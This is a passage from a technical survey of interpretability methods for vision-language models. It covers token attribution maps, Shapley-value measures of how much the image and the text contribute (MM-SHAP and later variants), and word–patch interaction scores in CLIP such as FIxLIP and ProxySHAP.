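*Explaining Multimodal LLMs via Intra-Modal Token Interactions* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed how earlier words are weighted and added more context from the image.

For text, this method compares the 50 most likely next words at each earlier position with the 50 most likely at the current one. For example, when the model is about to write "traffic", "light" may be on the list despite a low score. If the similarity between the two ranked lists is $r_k$, the earlier word's map gets a weight of $1 - r_k$. Earlier words whose predictions differ most from the current ones therefore count most towards the interference map, whereas TAM gives the most weight to related words.

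A single image patch may show only a small part of an object. The method therefore runs the model on copies of the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its original size, then enlarges the maps to the same size and averages them. In a model that accepts images of any size, a token in the half-size copy covers four times as much of the scene. For models with a fixed input size, the method pastes the smaller copy onto a blank canvas.

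They compared these changes on Qwen2-VL-2B, using TAM's noise filter throughout:

| Weighting of earlier words | Object score | Function-word score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 27.8% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| Related words count most (TAM) | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |
| Unrelated words count most | 27.1% | 91.4% | 41.8% |
| Unrelated words count most, three image sizes | 29.4% | 91.6% | 44.5% |

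Opposite weighting rules gave almost the same object score, so we can't tell from these results which earlier words cause the interference. Using several image sizes improved the object score, but two of the three maps come from resized images rather than the one that produced the answer, which makes the average harder to interpret as an explanation of that answer.

### Whether a token still describes its patch

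All of these maps assume that an image token mainly encodes its own patch. At the language model's input, this seems to hold for whole objects. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled all the image tokens in the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model, it named objects slightly more often (62%, up from 58%), but its score for drawing boxes around them fell from 35% to 2%. Shuffling tokens only within an object's outline changed neither result. When they copied tokens from the object into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match. The model therefore seems to take an object's identity from the vectors and its location from their positions. InternVL3.5 relied more on the exact arrangement, and shuffling within the object lowered its localisation score from 73% to 38%.

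The picture is less clear inside the vision encoder, where attention mixes the patches. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) reports that the meaning of a single token becomes more complex in deeper encoder layers. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, used causal tracing to measure which encoder tokens affect the output. For CLIP, they first recorded how well an image matched a description, then added noise to the image and measured the match again. Finally, they restored one token's original hidden state in one layer of the noisy run. The token's effect is the share of the lost score that this recovers:

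$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{restored}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the score from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring a token raises it to 0.27, the effect is 0.7. Across 100 examples, the correlation between this effect and the patch's overlap with the object's box was only 0.062. In six larger models, the average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

The overlap measure makes these correlations hard to interpret. It divides the shared area by the total area the patch and box cover together, so a patch completely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. Kumar S and colleagues treat a token with an effect of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as poorly aligned with the object, but its patch could be entirely inside the box. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, which is better evidence of poor alignment. Some of these may be the encoder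 sinks that Luo and colleagues found to contain a summary of the image.

These results are consistent with the evidence from LLaVA. Kumar S and colleagues restored single tokens inside the encoder, while Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced all of an object's tokens after the encoder. A model can depend on an object's tokens as a group even if some influential tokens are elsewhere.

### Training tokens to match their patches

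In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) try to preserve this locality through training. They argue that image tokens become less specific to their patches because they mix with text and because ordinary training rewards only the text predictions. The second explanation is more convincing, because the causal mask largely prevents image tokens from mixing with text.

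Their Logit Lens Loss uses boxes around objects. If $B$ is the set of image tokens in the box for "cat", $\bar{B}$ is the set of all other image tokens and $p_j$ is the logit lens probability of "cat" at token $j$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\log p_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|\bar{B}|}\sum_{j \in \bar{B}}\log(1 - p_j)$$

The first term rewards a high probability of "cat" inside the box, and the second rewards a low probability outside it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki add half of this loss to the ordinary training loss. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on outlining described objects (RefCOCO), detecting whether objects are present (POPE) and answering general questions (VQAv2):

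| Training | RefCOCO overlap | POPE accuracy | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.2% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1% | 90.5% | 80.6% |
| With Logit Lens Loss | 71.2% | 93.9% | 80.9% |

The improvement on POPE suggests that the training does more than make the maps look better. But the loss directly rewards maps that match the boxes, so a good match after training is weak evidence about which patches an answer depended on.

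### A high activation is not evidence of use

The most serious problem with these maps is that they use image tokens from the final layer. When the model writes a word, each layer computes the image tokens' keys and values from the output of the layer before it. No layer comes after the final one, so replacing the image tokens' final hidden states with zeros would leave every word of the answer the same. A final-layer map may still resemble information that the model used in earlier layers, but that needs a separate test.

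Maps from earlier layers can also show information that had no effect. In a picture of apples, Neo and colleagues found background tokens that matched numbers, possibly the number of apples. Replacing those tokens with an average token didn't change the model's description.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how often models encode the right information but still give a wrong answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. A small classifier used logit lens rankings from every layer to detect whether the object's tokens encoded the correct answer, and a second classifier checked for evidence of the object itself. Both types of evidence were present in an estimated 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% in more cautious estimates that allow for classifier mistakes. A map for "red" could therefore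 highlight a red traffic light even though the model answered "green".

They then increased the attention from the text to the object's tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the classifiers had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference suggests that the classifiers often detected information that the model could have used but didn't.

### The case for testing localisation

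Li and colleagues argue that tests based on masking the image don't suit models that generate text. Masking can change the whole answer, so the word "fork" may disappear, leaving no probability to compare. Testing every word against every region would also require many runs. Localisation gives a score for each object word without running the model again.

Li and colleagues support TAM with a placebo test that replaces a word's map with the map of a random earlier word. The object score fell from 27.4% to 6.2%, which shows that the maps are specific to their words. They call this a causal validation, but they changed only the map, not the model or its input, so the test doesn't show that the highlighted patches affected the answer.

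Teacher forcing keeps the answer from changing and reduces the number of runs. Chen and colleagues, among others, have since used masking to compare TAM with other methods.

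## Shapley values: how much the image and the text each contribute

Removing one region at a time can miss evidence that appears twice in the input, as with the tiles and thumbnail in InternVL3.5. Shapley values avoid this by measuring each token's effect in many contexts. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the players are tokens and the winnings are the change in the target.

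### Averaging over every order

Start with an empty input, in which a baseline replaces every token, and add the real tokens one at a time. Each token changes the target by some amount when it arrives, and that amount depends on which tokens came before it. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average of these changes over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

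Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of tokens that come before $i$ in that order. The function $v(S)$ is the target when only the tokens in the set $S$, called a coalition, are present.

To apply this calculation to the earlier street photograph, suppose also that the probability of "red" is 0.30 with only the street and 0.65 with only the bus and the sky. Each row below shows how much each region changes the probability when the regions are added in one particular order.

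| Order of adding | Bus | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, street, sky | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Bus, sky, street | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Street, bus, sky | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Street, sky, bus | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sky, bus, street | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Sky, street, bus | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.075 |

The averages sum to 0.80, the difference between the full image (0.90) and the empty one (0.10). This property is called completeness, and integrated gradients has it too. Shapley values are the only scores that always satisfy completeness while also giving interchangeable tokens equal scores, giving zero to tokens that never change the target, and, when the target is the sum of two others, equaling the sum of the scores for those two.

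Many orders share the same coalition before token $i$, so the formula can also run over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Calculating exact Shapley values requires running the model once for each coalition. Three regions have only $2^3 = 8$ coalitions, but 576 image tokens and a 12-word question have $2^{588}$, or about $10^{177}$. In practice, researchers group the tokens into fewer players and run the model on a random sample of coalitions.

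The simplest estimate averages the changes in the sampled coalitions. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead looks for scores that add up to the observed values as closely as possible:

$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) \approx \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$$

Kernel SHAP's linear fit gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, where a single player's effect is easiest to see. If the fit includes every coalition, it gives the exact Shapley values.

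### The text share in MM-SHAP

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) uses Shapley values to calculate what percentage of a model's prediction comes from the text and what percentage from the image. It tests LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, all older models that score how well a caption matches an image or choose an answer from a list.

The players are the text tokens and square patches of the image. The method removes a text token by replacing it with a special mask token, and removes a patch by turning its pixels black. It divides the image into more, smaller patches when the caption is longer, so that the text and the image have similar numbers of players. Most examples had 16 patches.

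The method then drops the signs of the Shapley values and adds them up:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

If two words have Shapley values of 0.3 and −0.1 and two patches have values of 0.2 and 0, the values without their signs add up to 0.4 for the text and 0.2 for the image. The text share is therefore 67%. Parcalabescu and Frank ignore the signs because they want to know whether a token affected the prediction, in either direction.

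Earlier measures of image use compared accuracy with and without the image. These fail on an individual wrong answer, because accuracy is zero with the image and usually zero without it, even if something in the image caused the mistake. They can also fail on correct answers. If a caption about a cat comes with a picture of a dog, the right answer is "no match", and it is still "no match" when the dog is blacked out. MM-SHAP avoids this problem because $v$ is the model's output score, which the method never compares with the correct answer.

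On VALSE, a benchmark of captions with one altered phrase, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and 56–62% for the ALBEF models. The correlation between text share and accuracy was close to zero, usually about 0.02. In one counting test, the wrong captions contained small numbers, which are common in training data. LXMERT's accuracy was 42.6% on this test and 69.2% on an easier one, but its text share was almost the same on both (46.4% and 47.3%).

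In another test, LXMERT's share was 35.5% for matching captions and 62.8% for captions taken from random other images. This suggests that a share can stay the same without the measure being insensitive.

### Answers and explanations

A model that writes its answer has a separate set of Shapley values for each output token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended MM-SHAP to these models. For output token $t$, they first rescale the scores of the $N$ input tokens so that their absolute values sum to 1:

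$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_i^t|}$$

They then average $r_j^t$ over the output tokens and calculate the text share as before, usually with 36 patches.

They applied this to four models with 7 billion parameters each, using 100 examples from each dataset. The models either answered first and then explained the answer, or reasoned step by step before answering. The text shares on VQAv2 were:

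| Model | Answer | Explanation afterwards | Reasoning beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 61% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 83% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 83% |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all four models relied mainly on text and used the image more for explanations than for answers. The text's share for answers was similar on GQA, another question dataset (86–96%), and on a version of GQA with weaker language biases (84–96%). These models came out between October 2023 and August 2024, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

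As in the "nature" example, the text shares may be high partly because the text gets credit for instructions on how to format the answer. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which applies the same approach to speech recognition from sound and video, leaves the prompt and special tokens out of the calculation.

Another problem with comparing answers and explanations is that scores with opposite signs can cancel when the method averages over output tokens. Suppose a word has rescaled scores of 0.8 and −0.8 for two output tokens, while a patch has 0.2 for both. The text share is 80% for each output token, but the word's average score is 0 and the patch's is 0.2, so the text share for the whole output is 0%.

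Explanations are longer than answers, which gives scores more opportunities to cancel. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that length can't explain their result, but matching the number of patches to the number of text tokens doesn't control for output length. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values separately for each output token before adding them up. Repeating the comparison that way would show how much of the difference remains.

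### A signed score for current models

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measured something more specific in nine models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL. They asked how far each token moves the model towards its language prior. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_{\emptyset}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

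where $p_{\text{text}}$ contains the probabilities of the possible answers when the model gets only the text, $p_S$ contains them for coalition $S$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A positive Shapley value means that a token moves the answer towards what the model would say without the image. A negative value means that it moves the answer away. The instructions stay in place throughout.

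The researchers average these values over the text tokens and over groups of image patches, giving $\bar{\phi}_T$ and $\bar{\phi}_I$. They combine the two averages into one score:

$$\mathrm{LPB} = \bar{\phi}_T - \left[\ln\!\left(1 + e^{-\bar{\phi}_I}\right) - \ln 2\right]$$

The score is low when the image strongly opposes the language prior. The bracketed expression is zero when the image has no average effect, and it limits how much the score rises when the image supports the prior.

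VLind-Bench-LP pairs statements with pictures that contradict common sense. On this benchmark, 96% of answers were correct in the tenth with the lowest scores, compared with 15% in the tenth with the highest scores. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average score was −0.68 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones.

This relationship is largely built into the benchmark. The model chooses between "true" and "false", and the answer it would give from the text alone is usually wrong, so moving away from that answer usually means moving towards the correct one. The score was much less informative on ordinary yes-or-no questions, where the text-only answer is often right. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it ranked a wrong answer above a correct one 63–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

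Training models to lower the score raised accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that training can change what the score measures, but the researchers measured the gain only on questions where ignoring the language prior helps. They also shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side, so the results may not apply to fine detail.

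Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues warn that average scores aren't comparable between models, because the scale depends on each model's answer without the image. We therefore can't use their results to determine whether current models use images more than the four older ones did.

### Scoring individual patches

A single score for the whole image doesn't show which parts of it mattered. *Patchwise Cooperative Game-based Interpretability Method for Large Vision-language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question fixed and treats each cell of a 12-by-12 grid over the image as a player. It divides the probability of the model's original answer among these cells.

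Even with only 144 players, the method would need far too many runs of a large model. It therefore trains a small two-layer network to imitate the model on one image and one question. It masks the image in 1,000 random ways, records the probability of the answer $A$ each time and trains the network to predict that probability from the list of visible patches:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\big(P_\theta(m) - P(A \mid I_m, T)\big)^2\Big]$$

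Here $m$ lists which patches are visible, $I_m$ is the masked image, $T$ is the question and $P_\theta$ is the small network's prediction. The method then estimates the Shapley values by sampling coalitions from the small network, which takes much less compute to run. Each explanation still took about 150 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 200 seconds for the 13B version on four graphics cards, because each new image or question needs a new network.

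In deletion tests on POPE, removing the 10% of pixels with the highest scores sharply lowered the probability of the answer, while removing the 90% with the lowest scores hardly changed it. The ranking is clearly useful, but the tests didn't include competing methods, so they don't show whether Shapley values are worth the extra time.

Zhu and colleagues compared their maps with those of LVLM-Interpret, an attention-based tool, on 891 images where people had marked the three most important patches. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, their method's top patch was on average 0.9 patch widths from the nearest patch people had marked, compared with 3.6 for LVLM-Interpret. This comparison measures plausibility, or agreement with human judgment, rather than faithfulness to what the model actually used.

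The maps were also useful for examining mistakes. When the model wrongly answered that there was a car in a picture, the map highlighted a truck. When the model missed a remote control in a woman's hand, the map highlighted her wrist.

The main risk is that the small network may be inaccurate for coalitions unlike those it was trained on. For example, if each patch had an even chance of being visible, almost all of the 1,000 training images would show between 54 and 90 patches. But Shapley values give equal weight to coalitions of every size, so the small network would have to extrapolate the model's behaviour to nearly empty and nearly complete images.

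### Two different cases with the same shares

Even exact Shapley values lose information about how the image and the text work together. With only two players, the image $I$ and the text $T$, and a value of zero for the empty input, the formula becomes

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I) + v(I,T) - v(T)\big], \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(T) + v(I,T) - v(I)\big]$$

Yuan and colleagues use this version to put image and text scores on a common scale. The table shows this version applied to two models with the same joint effect.

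| Case | Image alone | Text alone | Both | Image's Shapley value | Text's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence in both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Evidence only in combination | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first case, the question might mention "the red London bus" and then ask for its colour. The image adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. In the second case, the question might ask for the colour of the object on the left, so neither the image nor the question is useful alone. The image adds nothing if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, which also gives an average of 0.4.

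Both models have a text share of 50%, but without the image the first would lose 0.2 and the second would lose 0.8. To tell whether a model needs the image, one should therefore look at the four values behind the shares, or at an interaction score, which measures how far the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) separates these cases by dividing information into four parts. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.65 for information available only from the text, 0.55 for information available only from the image and text together, and 0.01 each for information available only from the image and information available from either one. Such a model needs the image for some of its answers, although the image provides almost no information by itself.

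### Choices that change the shares

The text share also depends on how researchers divide the input into players. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, tested six video models, treating each frame and each word as a player. They calculated the video's share from the same Shapley values in two ways, using either the total of the absolute values or their average per frame and per word. The results for four of the models on EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, were:

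| Model | Frames | Video share, totals | Video share, averages | Accuracy lost without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 20% | 51% | 14 points |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 15% | 16% | 26 points |
| LongVA | 128 | 12% | 7% | 10 points |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 30% | 14% | 26 points |

Averages favour InternVideo because it has few frames and many words, and totals favour VideoLLaMA3 because it has many frames. LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3 lost the same amount of accuracy without the video, although one had twice the other's total share. The test used only 50 questions, so the accuracy figures are rough.

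Most of the text share came from the answer options rather than the question. For VideoLLaMA3, the options accounted for 56% of the total and the question for 14%. When Pollard and Wray added more wrong options, the average contribution of each answer word fell, and those of the video and the question rose. A large text share on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean that the model is comparing the options rather than relying on a language prior.

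Patch size also matters because splitting a large patch can give smaller patches whose scores have opposite signs, and these no longer cancel once the method takes absolute values. Signed scores seem less sensitive to patch size. When Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tried three groupings with between 12 and about 71 image players, the order of the examples barely changed, with rank correlations of about 0.99.

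They also compared six ways of removing tokens from Qwen3-VL-4B's input. After removing the whole image, they measured how far the model's answer probabilities were from those it gave with text alone. Blocking attention to the image tokens came closest, with a distance of 0.37. Average or padding vectors gave distances of about 1.4, and black, grey or blurred images gave 2.7–3.3. The average score varied from −0.33 to −0.61 depending on the method, but the examples stayed in a similar order.

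This test removed all image tokens at once, so it can't detect information leaking between patches. When a method removes only some of the tokens after the vision encoder has run, the remaining ones may still contain information about the missing patches. MM-SHAP prevents this leak by blacking out the pixels before the encoder runs, but this gives the model an unfamiliar image.

The last choice is how many coalitions to sample. MM-SHAP uses 2n + 1 coalitions for n players, or about 81 for a typical caption, while Pollard and Wray used 5,000. A small sample may be enough for a signed summary. In tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between scores from 200 and 1,500 coalitions. They also trained a small network to predict the Shapley values. It took 0.13 seconds per example instead of 23, and the correlation was still about 0.99.

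Parcalabescu and Frank argue that small samples are acceptable for MM-SHAP too, because errors average out over a dataset. Errors in signed scores do average out, but taking absolute values turns random errors into a positive total, as it does with integrated gradients. Sampling more coalitions for each example reduces this bias, but averaging over more examples doesn't remove it.

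## Word and patch pairs in CLIP's matching score

CLIP, whose vision encoder produces LLaVA-1.5's image features, doesn't write text. The full model has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its whole input into a single vector. The output is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how well a caption $x_T$ matches an image $x_I$:

$$s = \frac{f_I(x_I) \cdot f_T(x_T)}{\lVert f_I(x_I)\rVert\,\lVert f_T(x_T)\rVert}$$

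CLIP combines the image and the caption only in this last step. Every term in the product multiplies a number from the image by one from the caption, so a patch's effect on the score depends on the caption. A patch showing a dog raises the score for "a dog with a ball" and may lower it for "an empty beach".

Scores for single tokens don't show which word the model matched to which patch. For "a dog with a ball", a heat map might highlight both the dog and the ball, but it would look the same if the model had matched "dog" to the ball and "ball" to the dog. Telling these cases apart requires a score for each pair of a word and a patch.

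### What two tokens add together

A pairwise interaction is the effect of two tokens together minus their separate effects. If $v$ is the similarity and $S$ is the set of other visible tokens, the interaction between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The table uses invented similarities, multiplied by 100. The word "dog" is visible throughout the last row.

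| Pair | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch and "dog" | 10 | 12 | 11 | 22 | 9 |
| Ball patch and "dog" | 10 | 12 | 11 | 9 | −4 |
| Two patches of the same dog | 11 | 22 | 22 | 24 | −9 |

A dog patch and the word "dog" complement each other, so their interaction is positive. The ball patch and "dog" interact negatively because they conflict. The two dog patches also interact negatively, but because they are redundant: either one is almost enough to match the word. A negative score alone therefore doesn't show whether a pair is conflicting or redundant.

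The sign also depends on the target. In *MultiSHAP*, Wang and Wang (2025) calculated interactions for ViLT, a model that chooses an answer from a list. When ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", the word "white" had negative interactions with the patches showing the white dog. This makes sense because a white dog is evidence for "yes". Their averages over whole datasets are harder to interpret because positive interactions made up 52–56% of the total size of all interactions, close to the roughly 50% that random noise would give.

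### FIxLIP

The interaction between two tokens depends on which other tokens are visible, so a method has to average it over many contexts. Shapley interactions extend Shapley values to pairs and, like them, give the same total weight to every context size. With 49 patches and 15 words, contexts with two other visible tokens count as much in total as contexts with 30. But an image with only one visible patch is unlike anything CLIP normally receives.

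FIxLIP, which Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, lets the user control how much of the input stays visible. Banzhaf interactions take their name from John Banzhaf, who studied voting power in the 1960s. The weighted version keeps each token visible with probability $p$, independently of the others:

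$$e_{ij} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-2-|S|}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of tokens. With $n = 64$, an average of 19 tokens are visible at $p = 0.3$, 32 at $p = 0.5$ and 45 at $p = 0.7$. In at least 95% of the masked inputs, the number of visible tokens is within eight of the average. A high $p$ therefore avoids nearly blank inputs.

The value of $p$ also changes the scores. Suppose the dog patch and "dog" have an interaction of 9 when a second dog patch is hidden and 1 when it is visible. The average is 6.6 at $p = 0.3$, 5.0 at $p = 0.5$ and 3.4 at $p = 0.7$. Evidence that appears twice gets a lower score at a high $p$ because the other copy is usually visible.

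As KernelSHAP does for single tokens, FIxLIP samples random masks $M$ and fits a regression to the results:

$$v(M) \approx e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

The $e_{ij}$ that minimise the regression's expected squared error are the weighted Banzhaf interactions. The regression includes pairs of patches and pairs of words as well as word-patch pairs. For a conventional heat map, a token's score is $e_i + p\sum_j e_{ij}$.

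Sampling takes much less compute because CLIP encodes images and captions separately. FIxLIP can encode 1,000 masked images and 200 masked captions, then compare every image with every caption, which gives 200,000 similarities from 1,200 encoder runs. This works because $p$ applies to each token independently, so the image masks don't depend on the caption masks. Baniecki and colleagues note that it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split this way.

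The 200,000 similarities are not independent, however, because they reuse the same images and captions. Baniecki and colleagues prove a worst-case bound under which these similarities estimate the regression error about as precisely as 167 independent samples would. For SigLIP-2, a newer model similar to CLIP, the shortcut made the model's part of the calculation more than 20 times faster and the whole calculation about five times faster.

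### Pair scores from gradients

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, calculate word–patch scores without masking individual tokens. They apply the four-term difference to the whole image $a$ and the whole caption $b$, with a black image $r_a$ and a row of padding tokens $r_b$ as baselines:

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

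They then use integrated gradients, with a separate path for each encoder. The score for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i \left(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\right)(b - r_b)_j$$

where $J^a_{ki}$ is the average gradient of number $k$ in the image vector with respect to feature $i$, and $J^b_{kj}$ is the same for the text. Adding up the features of a patch and a word gives the score for that pair.

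In effect, the method estimates what each patch adds to the image vector and what each word adds to the text vector, then takes the dot product of the two. If a dog patch adds (2, −1) and the word "dog" adds (3, 1), their score is 6 − 1 = 5. If a ball patch adds (−1, 2), its score with "dog" is −3 + 2 = −1.

The scores add up to the four-term difference, apart from the error from using a limited number of steps (usually 50). They add up to the similarity only if the three terms with baselines are close to zero. Moeller and colleagues usually measure the scores at the encoders' second-to-last layer, where attention has already mixed information between patches.

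### Tests of the pair scores

Moeller and colleagues removed patches in order of their score while leaving the caption unchanged. On OpenAI's CLIP, the area under the similarity curve was 16.3, where lower is better, compared with 20.5 for a random order. Four other methods for scoring pairs got 20.3 to 24.0, so none was much better than random.

A second test avoided masked inputs by replacing an object in the caption with a plausible but wrong one. In 100 handwritten examples, the similarity and the score between the object's name and its region each fell 95.2% of the time. For automatically generated captions, the similarity fell 89.1% of the time and the score fell 74.1% of the time. The scores mostly changed in the right direction on ordinary sentences, but this test doesn't show whether they rank the patches correctly.

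Negative scores also gave evidence of mismatches. In photographs with two different objects, the score between an object's name and its own region was positive 97.1% of the time, while the score between its name and the other object's region was negative 65.6% of the time. About half of the worst localisation failures were in scenes such as bathrooms and baseball fields, where certain objects usually appear together. Some of the maps for these failures may still be faithful.

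Baniecki and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could match several names to several objects. They combined four ImageNet photographs into one picture and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. The score is the share of the total interaction size that has the expected sign, which is positive between a name and its own object and negative between a name and the other objects. Random interaction values score 0.25.

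| Method | One name | Two names | Four names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy rules | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Second-order gradients | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The first two methods give a patch the same score for every word, so they were bound to do worse as the captions named more objects. The test is a useful check of whether pair scores distinguish between objects, but it assumes that mismatched pairs should have negative interactions.

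Deletion and insertion tests are better evidence of faithfulness. Baniecki and colleagues ran them on 1,000 captioned photographs from MS COCO, removing words and patches together. FIxLIP did better than single-token methods and second-order gradients. Setting $p$ to 0.7 worked best when at least half of the input was visible, and 0.3 when less was visible. The tests used the photographs that CLIP matched most strongly to their captions, so the results may not carry over to poor matches.

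The second-order gradients did well in the deletion test with a fixed caption, where scores between words and patches are enough to rank the patches. They did poorly when words and patches were deleted together, probably because a method must then also account for redundancy within the image and within the caption, which these gradient scores leave out.

In one photograph of parking meters, the strongest interaction FIxLIP found was between "doll" in the caption and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". Readers could easily miss this match in a heat map.

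### Fewer model calls with ProxySHAP

With 64 tokens, FIxLIP's regression has 2,081 unknowns (2,016 pair terms, 64 single-token terms and a constant), so 1,000 sampled similarities can't determine them all. The main experiments used about two million similarities per explanation.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regression with a set of decision trees. Its method, ProxySHAP, trains the trees to predict the similarity from the list of visible tokens, then calculates the trees' interactions exactly. Suppose a tree predicts 20 when both the dog patch and "dog" are visible and 10 otherwise. The four-term difference is 20 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 10, and calculating it requires no further runs of CLIP.

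For larger trees, ProxySHAP adds up the contributions of the leaves, the end points where the tree makes its predictions. For a leaf with prediction $c$, the contribution to the Banzhaf interaction of a pair at $p = 0.5$ is

$$(-1)^u\,\frac{c}{2^{d-2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of different tokens that the tree checks on the way to the leaf, and $u$ is how many tokens of the pair must be hidden to reach it. A leaf contributes nothing unless the tree checks both tokens of the pair on that path. If it also checks two others, the contribution is divided by four, because those two are in the required state in a quarter of all contexts.

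*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method, also uses trees, but extracting interactions from them can become exponentially slower as the trees get deeper. Butler and colleagues found that when a large group of tokens had a strong interaction, most of the groups formed by leaving out one token did too. Trees suit this pattern because they can build up such interactions one token at a time.

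Thies and colleagues compared the methods on 200 image–caption pairs from MS COCO, using two sizes of CLIP and between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls per explanation. Each explanation covered about 60 to 72 tokens. For the same computing time, ProxySHAP did better on deletion and insertion than FIxLIP's regression and ProxySPEX. An optional correction for the trees' errors made ProxySHAP about ten times slower without improving the results.

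The main comparison used one similarity per model call. FIxLIP's shortcut pairs every masked image with every masked caption, so 1,000 calls gave about 26,000 similarities for the larger token grid and 279,000 for the smaller one. ProxySHAP still helped when there were few calls, especially on the larger grid, but saving calls matters less when CLIP can produce so many similarities from so few calls.

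### From a similarity to a written answer

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens. A version of CLIP with 196 patches has 25,425 pairs for a 30-token caption. For a 12-word question, a model with LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens would have about 173,000 pairs, and one with 2,880 image tokens would have 4.2 million.

For the larger version of CLIP, FIxLIP first selects the 72 tokens with the strongest single-token scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This selection can discard a token that matters only in combination with others, if its effects in different contexts cancel out. Calculating only word–patch pairs instead leaves 5,880 pairs but misses redundancy between patches.

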